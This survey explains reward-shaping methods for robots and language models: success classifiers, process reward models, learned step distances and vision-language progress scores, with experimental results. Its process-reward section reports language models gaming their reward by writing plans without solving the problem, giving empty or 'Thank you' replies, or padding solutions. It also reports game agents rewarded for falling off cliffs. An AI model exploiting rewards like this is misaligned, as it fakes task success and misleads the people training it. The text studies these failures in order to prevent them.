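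New data soon corrects this mistake. After one failure on the risky route, w⁺ there is 0.1 and w⁻ is 0.5, and the extra reward falls from +1 to −0.08 per step. The theorem's claim about any set of episodes fails in this system, but an algorithm that keeps collecting episodes recovers from the mistake. If the designer froze the classifier after the lucky attempt, the agent would keep taking the risky route.

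But more data doesn't remove every such case. Suppose instead that the risky route succeeds 70% of the time and its outcome is clear after the first step, while on the safe route the mug can slip only at the very end. Suppose also that the data is unlimited and split evenly between the routes. For nine steps, the risky route earns +1 per step in 70% of episodes and −1 in the rest, an average of 3.6 in total. The safe route earns only 0.04 per step, because its success is likely but not certain until the end. Over the whole episode, the expected totals are about 4.7 for the risky route and 2.1 for the safe one, so the policy with the highest expected reward takes the risky route and succeeds 70% of the time instead of 90%.

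Tsao and colleagues name determinism as the main limitation of their theory. Their experiments also used a neural network instead of counts, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from their results rather than the theory.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Most of the experiments started from a pretrained policy that sometimes succeeded. One training method, DSRL, learns which noise to feed into that policy. Another, residual reinforcement learning, learns a correction to add to the policy's actions. Simulated results are averages over three runs.

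| Setting | With success visitation matching | With other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 16 kitchen tasks | over 80% success | lower final success or slower learning |
| RoboCasa, 3 tasks moving objects to a cabinet | about 90% | no improvement |
| Real arm, 3 tasks | over 80% | sparse reward alone was slower on one task and failed to learn two |
| π₀, 4 LIBERO tasks | 90% in about half the steps | 90% with the sparse reward alone |

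The LIBERO comparison included a novelty bonus and two other ways of shaping a sparse reward. With DSRL, it also included progress estimates from a vision-language model. The real arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. A person supplied the success signal, and each run took 1 to 1.5 hours. Each point on the real-arm learning curves averages only 20 trials, so a small difference there would mean little, but the sparse reward's failure to improve two of the policies is a large difference. π₀, a general-purpose robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters, started with success rates of 10% to 30% on the chosen tasks.

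When a policy learned from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations, the method clearly beat the sparse reward but did no better than imitation. On two Robomimic benchmark tasks, it did about as well as GAIL, whose only positives are the demonstrations. Tsao and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that fails every time at first produces only negatives, so both classifiers learn from nearly the same examples. In the pretrained setting, a version of GAIL with positives taken only from the first 20 episodes did worse, which suggests that adding new successes matters there.

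Failed episodes were also important. In one Robomimic task, Tsao and colleagues replaced some of the negatives with successful episodes, and the agent learned more slowly the more successes they mixed in. This is indirect evidence against labelling all visited states as negatives, as VICE does, at least for an agent that often succeeds.

Using the classifier's log-ratio as a reward worked much better than training the policy to maximise f directly, or sampling many actions and picking the one with the highest f. This is probably because f reflects how past policies fared after each action, while reinforcement learning can plan for better later actions than those policies took. The exact form of the reward mattered less. Other increasing functions of f also beat the sparse reward, though the log-ratio was the most consistent.

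### What the data must contain

Without any successes, w⁺ is zero everywhere and the extra reward is the same constant for every action. The lowest starting success rate among the LIBERO tasks was 1%, which gives an 82% chance that 20 initial episodes contain no success. In that case, the agent has to find its first success without guidance. MURAL is meant to help with that search, whereas a future-success classifier speeds up learning after the first success. C-learning and contrastive learning can start without any successes because every state the agent reaches can serve as a goal, but their scores for the real goal are not very informative until the data covers the region around it.

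The score also reflects the mistakes of the policies that collected the data. Suppose a robot learns to turn a mug's handle toward its gripper, the best preparation for lifting it, but then drops the mug every time. The classifier gives turning the handle a low score, so the robot may stop doing it before it learns to grip properly. C-learning partly corrects for this by using the current policy to choose the next action when it calculates labels. Success visitation matching keeps all old episodes, so early failures can lower the score long after the agent has improved.

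### Process reward models

Rewards are also sparse when language models solve mathematics problems, since a program can check only the final answer. A process reward model scores each step of the written solution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a model that estimates the probability q that a step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. The book gives log q as a possible reward.

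People can label each step for such a model as correct or incorrect. Alternatively, a program can have a language model complete the solution many times from the same point and record how often it gets the right answer, which makes the score an estimate of value. Tsao and colleagues note that robots can't easily collect the second kind of label, because they would have to return to the same intermediate state repeatedly.

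Adding up step scores creates the same problem as giving a goal classifier's score as a reward at every step. If good steps have positive scores, a long incorrect solution can get a higher total than a short correct one. If each step's score is log q, the total favors shorter solutions instead. Three steps with q = 0.9 total −0.32 and ten total −1.05, so the model is rewarded for writing fewer steps even when all of them are right.

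*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens during training. (This is not the Cheng who studied improvable heuristics.) In one example, a language model had to rotate a complex number. Its first three steps described the plan and earned high scores, but the calculation that followed contained mistakes. When each step's credit was the sum of all scores from that step onward, the first step received +2.54 and the first wrong step received −1.07. Training on these credits makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, and the model learned to describe plans without solving the problem.

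They fix this by defining a solution's value as its lowest step score instead of the sum. Each step up to the worst one receives the worst score as its credit, and later steps receive nothing. Extra high-scoring steps then earn no reward. In practice they use a smooth version that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores. In the rotation example, the first step's credit becomes −0.14 and the first wrong step's becomes −0.32, so every step of the failed solution becomes less likely, especially the first mistake.

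Training of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed after 25 updates when the step scores were summed. Using the lowest score instead kept training stable for more than 200 updates, and the model did about as well on five mathematics benchmarks as one trained on checked answers. On one benchmark, it reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many updates as training on checked answers took. But at update 270 the model began exploiting the scores with empty replies or ones such as "Thank you." The process reward model gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed, because it scores each step without seeing what comes after it.

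Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems delayed or prevented this exploitation and raised the average benchmark score to 53.3, compared with 48.3 for checked answers alone. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Even with checked answers, when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in another run, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates.

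Work from 2026 treats exploitation as an open problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites evidence that process reward models often rely on shallow signs of consistency instead of an argument's logic, and tests these models by training policies against them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) repeats the claim that summing is a main cause. This survey also describes Cooper, a method that updates the reward model along with the policy, similar to how VICE retrains its classifier on new negatives.

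### Paying for progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) sets the reward for each step to the chance of a correct final answer after the step minus the chance before it. Suppose a language model has a 95% chance of solving a problem both before and after it restates the question. Restating the question then gets a reward of 0, whereas rewarding the chance itself would give 0.95 for every restatement. In the paper's experiments, rewarding the success chances of a strong model produced policies that only rephrased the question.

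These chances depend on the prover, the model that completes the solution. If the prover is the policy being trained, the progress reward adds nothing, because standard algorithms already compare each step with the policy's average. If the prover is too strong, it succeeds from almost anywhere and the differences disappear, as they do in the undiscounted score of an agent that always reaches the goal. The differences also disappear if the prover is too weak, because it fails from almost anywhere.

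One way to make a stronger prover is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. The table shows how much a useful step raises this prover's success rate on a hard problem and on an easier one.

| Attempts K | Hard problem: one attempt's chance rises from 5% to 10% | Easier problem: it rises from 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.00001 |

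Four attempts give a clear signal on both problems, while 32 give almost none on the easier one. When Setlur and colleagues used these scores to guide a search for solutions, four attempts also worked better than two or 32.

Setlur and colleagues add the progress reward to the reward for a correct answer, and credit each step only with its own progress. Progress summed over the rest of a solution equals the final outcome minus the prover's current chance of success, so crediting a step with that sum would teach the policy nothing new. Because steps are credited separately, the guarantee for potential-based shaping, which concerns sums over whole episodes, doesn't apply. Setlur and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on how much each update improves the policy. The bound is higher when the prover distinguishes well between the policy's possible steps, and lower when the steps that are good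 for the prover differ from those that are good for the policy.

In reinforcement learning with models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over a reward for the final answer alone, and matched that reward's accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The smaller model was the better prover for policies of both sizes. The policies overtook their provers within a few updates, but the progress scores kept helping even though they were never retrained. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) instead derives detailed scores from the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible rating, and reports faster reinforcement learning in both robotics and mathematics.

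## Can the number of steps to the goal be learned and used as the reward?

A future-success classifier estimates whether the agent will reach the goal. The same recordings also show how many steps the agent took. If the gripper first touched the mug at step 12 and the mug reached the coaster at step 40, those two states are 28 steps apart. A network can learn to predict this distance without success labels, and the designer can use the negative of the predicted distance as the reward.

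### Dynamical distance learning

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, train a network d on pairs of states from the same episode. If the two states occurred at steps i and j, with i first, the loss is

½ (d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))².

An episode of 200 states contains 19,900 such pairs. The best-fitting d is the average number of steps the policy took from the first state to the second, in the episodes that visited both. Episodes have limited length, so the data leave out the longest trips and the estimates are somewhat too low.

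The method repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy for an episode.
2. Fit d to the recent episodes.
3. Choose a goal g from the states the agent has recently visited.
4. Update the policy, with −d(s, g) as the reward at every step.

The goal has to be a state the agent has already visited, because d is unreliable for states unlike those in its training data. To steer the agent toward the real task, a person compares the current goal with the final images of ten recent episodes and picks the one closest to the desired result. The agent moves at random in the last tenth of each episode, so it may find a better state for the person to pick next time.

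A real robot hand with nine joints had to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. The person answered ten of these queries, all in the first four hours of an eight-hour run. The hand learned the task about as well as it did with a hand-written shaped reward, or with VICE and 20 photographs of successful outcomes.

In the five-by-five grid with the wall, an exact step distance would lead the agent to the goal at any discount factor γ, whereas the goal classifier's p did so only when γ was high enough. The reward is the negative of the distance, so it is −10 at the start and −9 after the first move of the detour. After t moves, the agent is at least 10 − t steps from the goal on any route. The shortest route always matches this minimum, so it earns the highest possible reward at every step. Hartikainen and colleagues prove a related result for distances that describe the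 current policy. In a deterministic system, if refitting the distance and optimising the policy again leaves the policy unchanged, that policy takes the shortest path.

### Why following the distance can be a gamble

The learned distance averages only over trips that reached the goal, so it ignores the risk of failure. Hartikainen and colleagues illustrate this with two routes to a goal. The risky route passes through a single state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise gets permanently trapped. The safe route passes through two states and always reaches the goal. The distance is 2 by the risky route, whatever p is, and 3 by the safe route. An agent that greedily moves to the state with the smallest distance therefore takes the risky route even if it fails 99 times in 100.

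Their remedy is to treat the distance as a cost and minimise its sum over the episode, so that a trapped agent keeps adding to the total. For their analysis they let d count steps whether or not the agent arrives. Without discounting, the first step spent short of the goal then adds 1 to the total, the second adds 2, the third adds 3 and so on. The total is 1 + 2 = 3 if the agent arrives by the risky route and 6 if it takes the safe route. If it stays trapped until the end of a fifty-step episode, the total is 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275. The risky route is therefore worth taking only if p is above 0.998. An agent that minimised its expected number of steps would take it whenever p was above 0.979, so summing the distances makes the agent more cautious than speed alone requires.

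In practice, though, the network learns only from completed trips. No episode leads from the trap to the goal, so the regression has no target for that pair, and d in the trap is whatever the network extrapolates. This may not matter much if the episode continues after the agent falls into the trap. If p is 0.5 and the network outputs a distance of only 1 there, the risky route still has an expected total penalty of 25 after the first state, compared with 3 for the safe route. But if the episode ends when the agent falls into the trap, the risky route's total penalty is only 1, and the agent prefers it at any p. Any negative reward can create this bias toward ending episodes.

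Summing also helped in a simulated version of the valve task, where an agent that greedily minimised the distance failed to learn, whether it worked from images or exact positions. The simulator was deterministic, so the gamble can't explain the failure, and Hartikainen and colleagues say they don't fully understand the result.

### Distances with a direction

Regression on time gaps also learns nothing about pairs of states that never occur in the same episode. Suppose one episode in the grid goes from the start to the top of the detour in four steps, and another goes from there to the goal in six. No episode covers the whole trip, so the regression has no target for it. The triangle inequality supplies one, since the whole trip needs at most 4 + 6 = 10 steps. Researchers call combining parts of different episodes in this way stitching.

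The distance must also be asymmetric, because a symmetric one will be wrong in at least one direction when the agent can't undo an action. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives a short proof.

Wang and colleagues meet both requirements with a network that is a quasimetric whatever its weights are. Training pushes randomly chosen pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded step at 1 or less. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. If the dynamics are deterministic and the data cover enough of the state space, the learned distance is the number of steps the best policy would take, even if the data came from a poor one. In tests on MountainCar with data from a policy that acted at random, only their method, of those compared, accurately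 recovered the true distances. It failed when they replaced the quasimetric with a symmetric distance.

*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* describes a continuous version of this method for an agent that can move at the same speed in any direction. The true distance to the goal then has a slope of 1, which is also the slope that a gradient penalty aims for in a classifier. Straight-line distance has the same slope but ignores walls, so the right slope alone doesn't ensure that a learned distance accounts for them.

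This kind of training also favors risky paths when outcomes are random. The limit of 1 applies to every step in the data, including the lucky ones, so a single successful crossing of thin ice makes the far side look close. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib et al., 2026) gives an example in which the direct path over the ice takes 10 time steps, but half the time the agent falls through and stays there for the rest of the 50-step episode. The direct path therefore takes 30 steps on average, so a detour that takes 20 is better.

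Their method plans with a world model, a network that predicts how actions change the state. For each plan, it samples eight possible futures and averages the learned distance to the goal over them. This average penalises a fall much only if the distance is asymmetric. Falling takes one step, so a symmetric distance treats climbing back up as one step too. By the triangle inequality, the fall then adds at most one step to the distance to the goal. On four simulated tasks with such hazards, the planner succeeded 88.9% of the time with the asymmetric distance and 61.1% with a symmetric one. Using the asymmetric distance with only one predicted future per plan, it succeeded 67.9% of the time. The planner did poorly on tasks that involved moving objects. In one of them, the world model's features barely changed when a cube moved, so no distance computed from them could have helped much.

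### Counting failures in the distance itself

*Learning Temporal Distances* puts the risk of failure into the distance. Its successor distance is

d(s, g) = min over policies of log [ p(g later | now at g) / p(g later | now at s) ],

where "later" means after a random number of steps, drawn as in C-learning. The paper starts from the score that contrastive learning produces. The negative of that score isn't a distance, because it need not be zero between a state and itself. Subtracting the goal's distance to itself fixes this, and the paper proves that the result is a quasimetric even when outcomes are random.

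If the agent can stay at the goal, the top probability is 1. If it is also certain to reach the goal after n steps, the bottom probability is γⁿ, so the distance is n · log(1/γ), which is proportional to the number of steps. On the risky route, the bottom probability is pγ². With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.5, the chance of failure adds log 2, or 0.69, to the distance, the same amount that 69 extra steps would add.

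The definition takes the minimum over all policies, but contrastive training on recorded episodes estimates the distance for the policy that collected them. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Temporal Metric Distillation, which starts from this estimate and adds two conditions to obtain the distance for the best policy.

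- The distance from a state s to the same state with an action a already chosen, written (s, a), is zero. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) can then be no greater than d((s, a), g) for any action, including the best one.
- After an action, e^(−d) equals γ times its average over the possible next states. A lucky outcome therefore counts only as often as it happens.

Enforcing these conditions repeatedly, together with the triangle inequality, provably leads to the best policy's distance if the data cover every state and action. Real datasets rarely have such full coverage, and in practice training only penalises violations on sampled examples.

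The table applies each ideal distance to the two routes, with p = 0.5. Dividing the successor distances by log(1/0.99) converts them to steps.

| Distance | Whose steps it measures | Risky route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamical distance | the recent policy's, on trips that arrived | 2 | 3 |
| Quasimetric learning (Wang and colleagues) | the best policy's, with the luckiest recorded outcomes | 2 | 3 |
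| Successor distance, contrastive training | those of the policy that collected the data | 71 | 3 |
| Temporal Metric Distillation | the best policy's | 71 | 3 |

A distance that counts the best policy's steps to the goal can be correct and still lead the agent down a route it can't yet follow. The current policy's distance reflects what the agent can do now, but it has to keep changing as the agent improves.

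### ChronoSRL

*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) measures the distance to the goal by the number of steps the current policy takes, but doesn't use this distance as the reward. As in contrastive learning, the network encodes the state and action separately from the goal. Two losses control the straight-line distance between the two encodings.

When the agent reached the goal after τ steps, the time loss pulls the distance toward τ · log(1/γ). With γ = 0.999, a goal 1,000 steps away has a distance of 1. When the agent didn't reach the goal within 1,000 steps, the separation loss pushes the distance up to at least 1. It does the same for states paired with goals from other examples in the training batch. Some of those goals may be closer than that, and Bohlinger and Peters accept that error.

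Two further outputs discourage the policy from gambling on unreliable actions. One predicts the probability of arriving at the goal at each of the next 1,000 steps, and the other predicts the probability of being near the goal at each later step. The policy learns to shorten the predicted wait and to spend more time near the goal. Suppose two actions both lead to the goal in 200 steps when they succeed, but one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. Both have a distance of about 0.2, but their predicted waits are 226 and 587 discounted steps, so the policy chooses the reliable action.

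Bohlinger and Peters tested ChronoSRL mainly on seven simulated tasks. In four, a four-legged ant had to get through a maze. In the other three, a humanoid had to walk to a goal, either in the open or through one of two mazes. With networks of eight or more layers, ChronoSRL learned faster than three earlier methods on every task. Its eight-layer agents reached the goal in 98% or 99% of ant-maze episodes, compared with 34% to 92% for the other methods. The next table shows the effect of changing parts of the method, measured in steps spent at the goal out of 1,000 and averaged over all of training and four runs.

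| Version | Humanoid | Ant, hardest maze | Ant, goal behind a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 541 | 682 | 801 |
| No time or separation loss | 508 | 647 | 800 |
| No prediction of staying near the goal | 286 | 681 | 801 |
| Policy follows the distance directly | 17 | 70 | 70 |

The agent hardly learned when it followed the distance directly, much like the greedy agent in the valve task. Bohlinger and Peters didn't test minimizing the summed distance, so these results don't rule out that remedy. The first two rows also show that the time and separation losses helped the agent only a little. Most of the gain over earlier methods came from the predictions and from choosing actions two at a time.

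The two losses changed what the learned distance measured. In the maze with the goal behind a wall, Bohlinger and Peters checked whether the learned distance ranked positions by the number of steps left, after removing the effect of straight-line distance. The correlation was 0.62 for the full method, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. With neither loss, the learned distance depended about equally on the steps left and the straight-line distance. With only the separation loss removed, it followed the straight-line distance instead. The time loss covers only pairs of positions that an episode connects, so without the separation loss the network can still place positions on opposite sides of a wall close together. The agent nevertheless learned this maze just as fast without the two losses, because it acted on the predictions, not the learned distance.

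ChronoSRL failed on two tasks in which a robot arm had to push an object to a goal position. The object rarely moves before the arm has learned to push it, so most of the goals taken from recorded episodes were already satisfied. Only 3% to 4% of the training examples had a time to the goal above zero. The mug task also has a period with no visible progress, while the gripper travels around the mug. Bohlinger and Peters suggest including the gripper's position in the goal, so that progress is visible before the object moves.

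### Why far-off states look alike

Many planners skip the learned step distance and use the straight-line distance between a world model's features, its latent space. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, explain why this works poorly for distant goals. Let X be the features of a state and Y those of a goal that the agent reached k steps later. The average squared distance between them is

B(k) − 2q(k),

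where B depends on the two sets of features separately, through their means and variances, and q measures how much X and Y vary together. In their recordings, B changed little with k, so most of the information about time was in q. As k grows, the state reveals less and less about the goal, and q levels off.

For example, suppose each feature has a variance of 1 and its correlation with the same feature k steps later is 0.9ᵏ. The average squared distance per feature is then 2(1 − 0.9ᵏ). Going from one step away to two raises it by 0.18, while going from 20 steps to 21 raises it by 0.024. Noise can easily hide a difference that small, so a planner far from the goal can't distinguish plans that make progress from plans that don't.

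In two simulated mazes, Yu and Ye compared pairs of states five steps apart, each roughly 100 steps from the goal. The original distance gave the nearer state the lower cost in 53% of pairs in one maze and 50% in the other, which is about chance.

Their remedy is a small network trained on three states from one episode, an anchor, a near state that came later and a far state that came later still. The loss is

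max(0, 1 + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far)),

which is zero once the far state is at least 1 farther from the anchor than the near one. The network therefore learns the order of distances rather than the number of steps. It raised the share of correct comparisons to 68% and 62%. Across four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 32.7% to 63.0%, although the world model stayed the same. The learned distance is symmetric, so it still can't represent a fall or a push that the agent can't undo.

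The planner's success also depends on where along a plan it applies the distance. On a cube-grasping task, scoring only the final predicted state gave a success rate of 63.3%, while averaging the distance over all the predicted states gave 4.0%, well below the original planner's 32.0%. Yu and Ye suggest that averaging penalises the arm for passing through necessary preparatory states whose learned distance to the goal is still large. A reward of −d at every step also adds up distances over the steps, so it carries the same risk. The risk comes from errors in the learned distance, because an exact step distance would fall during the preparation.

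### Long distances and unconnected states

*Hierarchical Distance Decomposition for Minimum-Action-Distance Estimation* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why learned distances are less accurate over long ranges. Errors add up as training passes information from step to step, a network of limited size may give similar outputs for very different large distances, and recorded episodes contain mostly short trips.

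*Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) describes multistep quasimetric estimation, which fits the distance over many steps at once. It works better over long horizons but can be sensitive to cases where the true values lack quasimetric structure.

Steccanella and colleagues leave the trained network alone and use only its short-range predictions.

1. Select landmarks from the recorded states, so that every recorded state has a landmark nearby in both directions.
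2. Connect two landmarks only if the network predicts a short distance between them.
3. Estimate a long distance as the shortest route from the start, through the landmarks, to the goal.

Adding a planner raised success rates in giant mazes. In the maze for a simple moving point, they rose from 0–7% to 98–100%. In the ant maze, they rose from at most 2% to 96–99% when the underlying distance was a quasimetric. With a symmetric distance, they rose from 0% to only 39% or 54%, because even its short-range predictions were too inaccurate.

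The method also bounds the error, but loosely. Suppose landmarks are 6 steps apart, each short prediction is off by at most half a step, and the true distance is 100. If the estimated route has 17 links between landmarks, the guarantee allows any estimate from about 90 to about 340. The proof also requires the graph to keep longer links than the maze experiments did, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover those results. The method doesn't remove the gamble either, because its target is the smallest number of actions that could possibly reach the goal, which assumes good luck at every step when outcomes are random.

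Distances are even harder to learn between states that no episode has connected. Suppose the agent in the grid has never gone through the opening. The regression of Hartikainen and colleagues has no target for the distance from the start to the goal. ChronoSRL assumes that this distance is at least 1,000 steps. Quasimetric training keeps increasing its estimate of the distance, as it would if the wall had no opening. Chowdhury and colleagues use this effect to recognise irreversible falls, since no recorded episode recovers from one, but the same thing happens when a route exists and the agent hasn't found it yet. The landmark graph has no chain of short links from the start to the goal, so it returns an infinite distance from every cell on the near side of the wall, and the reward doesn't increase as the agent approaches the opening.

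## Do pretrained vision-language models give a reward that tracks progress?

A step distance learned from the agent's own recordings can't guide it toward a goal that none of them reached. Vision-language models are trained on large collections of images and text from outside those recordings. A designer can use one to measure how well the camera image matches a description of the goal, or to estimate how much of the task is done.

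### Matching the image to a description of the goal

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, turns an image into one list of numbers and a sentence into another. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, and it is 1 when they point the same way. For the mug task, the designer writes "a mug on a coaster" and doesn't need photographs of success. Yu and colleagues list the work of Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) among methods that reward an agent for matching a goal, and cite Baumli and colleagues (2023) for using vision-language models without further training.

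The result is a ready-made goal classifier. CLIP's training raises the similarity between pictures and their own captions and lowers it for mismatched pairs, much as contrastive learning does with states and their futures. Apart from a scale and a constant, the ideal similarity is therefore

log(p(image | caption) / p(image)).

The similarity between an image and a caption compares how common the image is among pictures with that caption and among pictures in general. Like the ideal goal classifier's score, it doesn't depend on actions or the order of events. Any slope comes from features that help distinguish still pictures. These features may well make the similarity higher for a mug beside the coaster than for a mug at the far edge of the table, but they give us no reason to expect it to rise while the gripper moves around the mug.

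In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), agents trained with similarity rewards did worse than agents trained without them. The experiments used three games with sparse rewards, and the models that scored similarity had first been trained on expert play. In Minigrid, where the agent had to visit objects in a set order, PPO scored 24.9 with the game's reward alone. Two similarity rewards, each added separately, lowered the score to 12.4 and 19.4, while a novelty bonus raised it to 55.5. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game, agents earned similarity rewards for falling off cliffs.

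Huang and colleagues give two reasons why the similarity between a clip and an instruction can be a poor measure of progress. Instructions with similar wording can describe different outcomes, as in "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". Similarity also changes little when steps are out of order or missing, so an agent can score well for picking up a tool without fixing the machine. When the researchers reversed clips, cut them short or negated the instruction, similarity stayed high even though the clip no longer fulfilled the instruction.

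The scale of similarity scores is also unreliable. *Yuheng* (2026) notes that distances between features often lack a calibrated scale from 0 to 1, and become less reliable when the viewpoint, lighting or robot changes. *TOPReward* (2026) avoids similarity scores by estimating progress from a frozen model's answer probabilities. A text description can still be useful for making goal examples. *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* found that a classifier trained on edited images guided the agent better than using the text prompt directly.

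### Using time as the label

Videos show which states follow which, so they contain information about the dynamics that captions lack. In 2022 Ma and colleagues introduced value-implicit pretraining, which learns image features from video that can serve as a value for reaching a goal image. It assumes that the frames of a video lead toward its end. Their generative value learning (2024) uses an existing model without further training. It prompts the model to estimate how far along the task is in each frame of a video, and shuffles the frames so that the model can't just raise its estimate with each one. The estimates therefore depend on what the model has already learned about how tasks unfold.

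Many newer models train on an explicit label. In a successful video of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this label for expert demonstrations.

If the demonstrator takes the shortest route, T − t is the step distance to the goal, n, and the label t/T equals 1 − n/T. In the five-by-five grid with the wall, the labels along the ten-step route are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The top of the detour gets 0.4, where the goal classifier's p was only 0.001. Labels based on time can therefore provide a slope toward the goal that goal labels lack.

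But the scale depends on the length of the video. A state five steps from the goal is labeled 0.5 in a ten-step demonstration and 0.9 in a fifty-step one. The label also assumes that every step advances the task by the same amount, which is reasonable only if the demonstrator never hesitates or slips.

Suppose each frame's label is the fraction of the video that has elapsed, and a robot carrying the mug drops it at step 20 of a 40-step video and has it back in the same position at step 30. That position is labelled 0.5 the first time and 0.75 the second. At step 25, when the mug is lying on the table, the label is 0.625, so a model that fits these labels rewards the drop. Removing such videos leaves the model with no labels for a dropped mug. An agent in training will drop the mug often, and the model's output in those states will depend on how it generalises.

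Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that demonstrations rarely include mistakes. They marked errors in 3,156 robot episodes, all of which ended in success. In the parcel-handling task, recorded from human operators, the errors covered 461 frames, compared with 584,348 frames labelled with a stage of the task. In a bottle-scanning task that also included autonomous attempts with human corrections, the counts were 22,002 and 699,433.

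Playing part of a demonstration backwards is an easy way to create examples of lost progress, but a reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the cup descending in a closed gripper, not slipping out. Wang and colleagues instead lower the label during each marked error. Suppose a stage runs from 0.25 to 0.50 over 50 frames, with an error from frame 20 to frame 30. The label rises to 0.35, falls to 0.30 during the error, and then climbs twice as fast as before to reach 0.50 by frame 50. The label now moves in the right direction during the error, but a rule sets the size of the fall, regardless of how much work the error undid.

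### Event2Reward

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on comparisons of progress within the same attempt, called progress relations, instead of giving mistakes a number. If a cup slips from the gripper, nobody can say exactly how much progress remains, but it is clearly less than before the slip. The model also learns from time labels on successful attempts without marked events.

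For a loss followed by a recovery, the loss function is

max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²,

where p is the model's progress estimate during the loss, p_before and p_after are its estimates before the loss and after the recovery, and m is a margin. If those two estimates are 0.60 and 0.55 and the margin is 0.1, the penalty disappears once the dropped cup scores 0.45 or less. Other rules keep the score roughly level during a stall, stop it from rising when an attempt makes no further progress, and lower it after a loss without recovery.

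The relations came from a collection of about 100,000 robot recordings. A language model labeled the events in two passes, people labeled them independently, and a third party reviewed disagreements. In a subset of 8,146 attempts, the model's and people's labels agreed on the main category 87.6% of the time.

During reinforcement learning, potential-based shaping uses the frozen model's estimate as the potential, so a wrong estimate can slow learning but does not change which policy is best for the task reward.

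In a controlled comparison on four simulated tasks, the average success rate over training was 36.7% with time labels and relations, and 19.6% with time labels alone. Replacing the relations with comparisons between whole attempts gave 19.4%. The time labels were still necessary. When a model continued training on relations alone, its estimates satisfied more of the relations but varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, so they gave almost no shaping reward.

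The combined model was unreliable at recognising losses. On 46 held-out attempts with an unrecovered loss, it satisfied 54.5% of the relations, compared with 41.6% for time labels alone. Learning was much faster with the combined model, even though the improvement in direction was modest.

The next table gives success rates on 40 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, averaged over five runs. Robo-Dopamine, another progress model, adapted to each task from one demonstration, while Event2Reward and Robometer shared 200 attempts per group of tasks.

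| Task group | Task reward only | Robo-Dopamine | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8% | 36.7% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
| Object | 47.4% | 57.6% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| Goal | 66.4% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8% | 31.7% | 40.9% | 54.6% |

The average gain over the task reward alone was 18.2 percentage points. Robometer's estimates, by contrast, made learning worse in two of the four groups.

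On real robots, each method had 30 minutes to learn. Average success on three insertion tasks was 60.0% with Event2Reward, 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% with the task reward alone. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%. Before training, the model adapted to each task using five successful and five flawed attempts. Marking the events in the flawed attempts took about a minute.

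That small adaptation set may matter more than the large annotated collection. When Nie and colleagues skipped the training stage that used the collection but kept the adaptation, success on the Object tasks fell only from 72.2% to 70.1%.

### What the benchmarks measure

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. A model watches a whole episode, reads the instruction and scores the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most available recordings show successes, so the researchers made failure examples by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or by cutting it short. A person then checked every test example.

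They tested 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Their own 8-billion-parameter model did best, with scores off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91 and the worst model by 1.61. For comparison, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. Accuracy also varied with the setting. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another.

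This benchmark measures only the final result. Robometer's evaluation also covers scores within an episode, using 976 recordings from three institutions that none of the tested models had trained on. One measure is the correlation between a model's scores and elapsed time in successful videos, which was 0.94 for Robometer, 0.88 for RoboReward and 0.21 for generative value learning.

A model that output only the fraction of the video that had passed would get a perfect 1 on this measure, but it would reward an agent equally for working and for waiting. The correlation therefore can't show whether a model's scores level off when progress stalls or fall when progress is lost.

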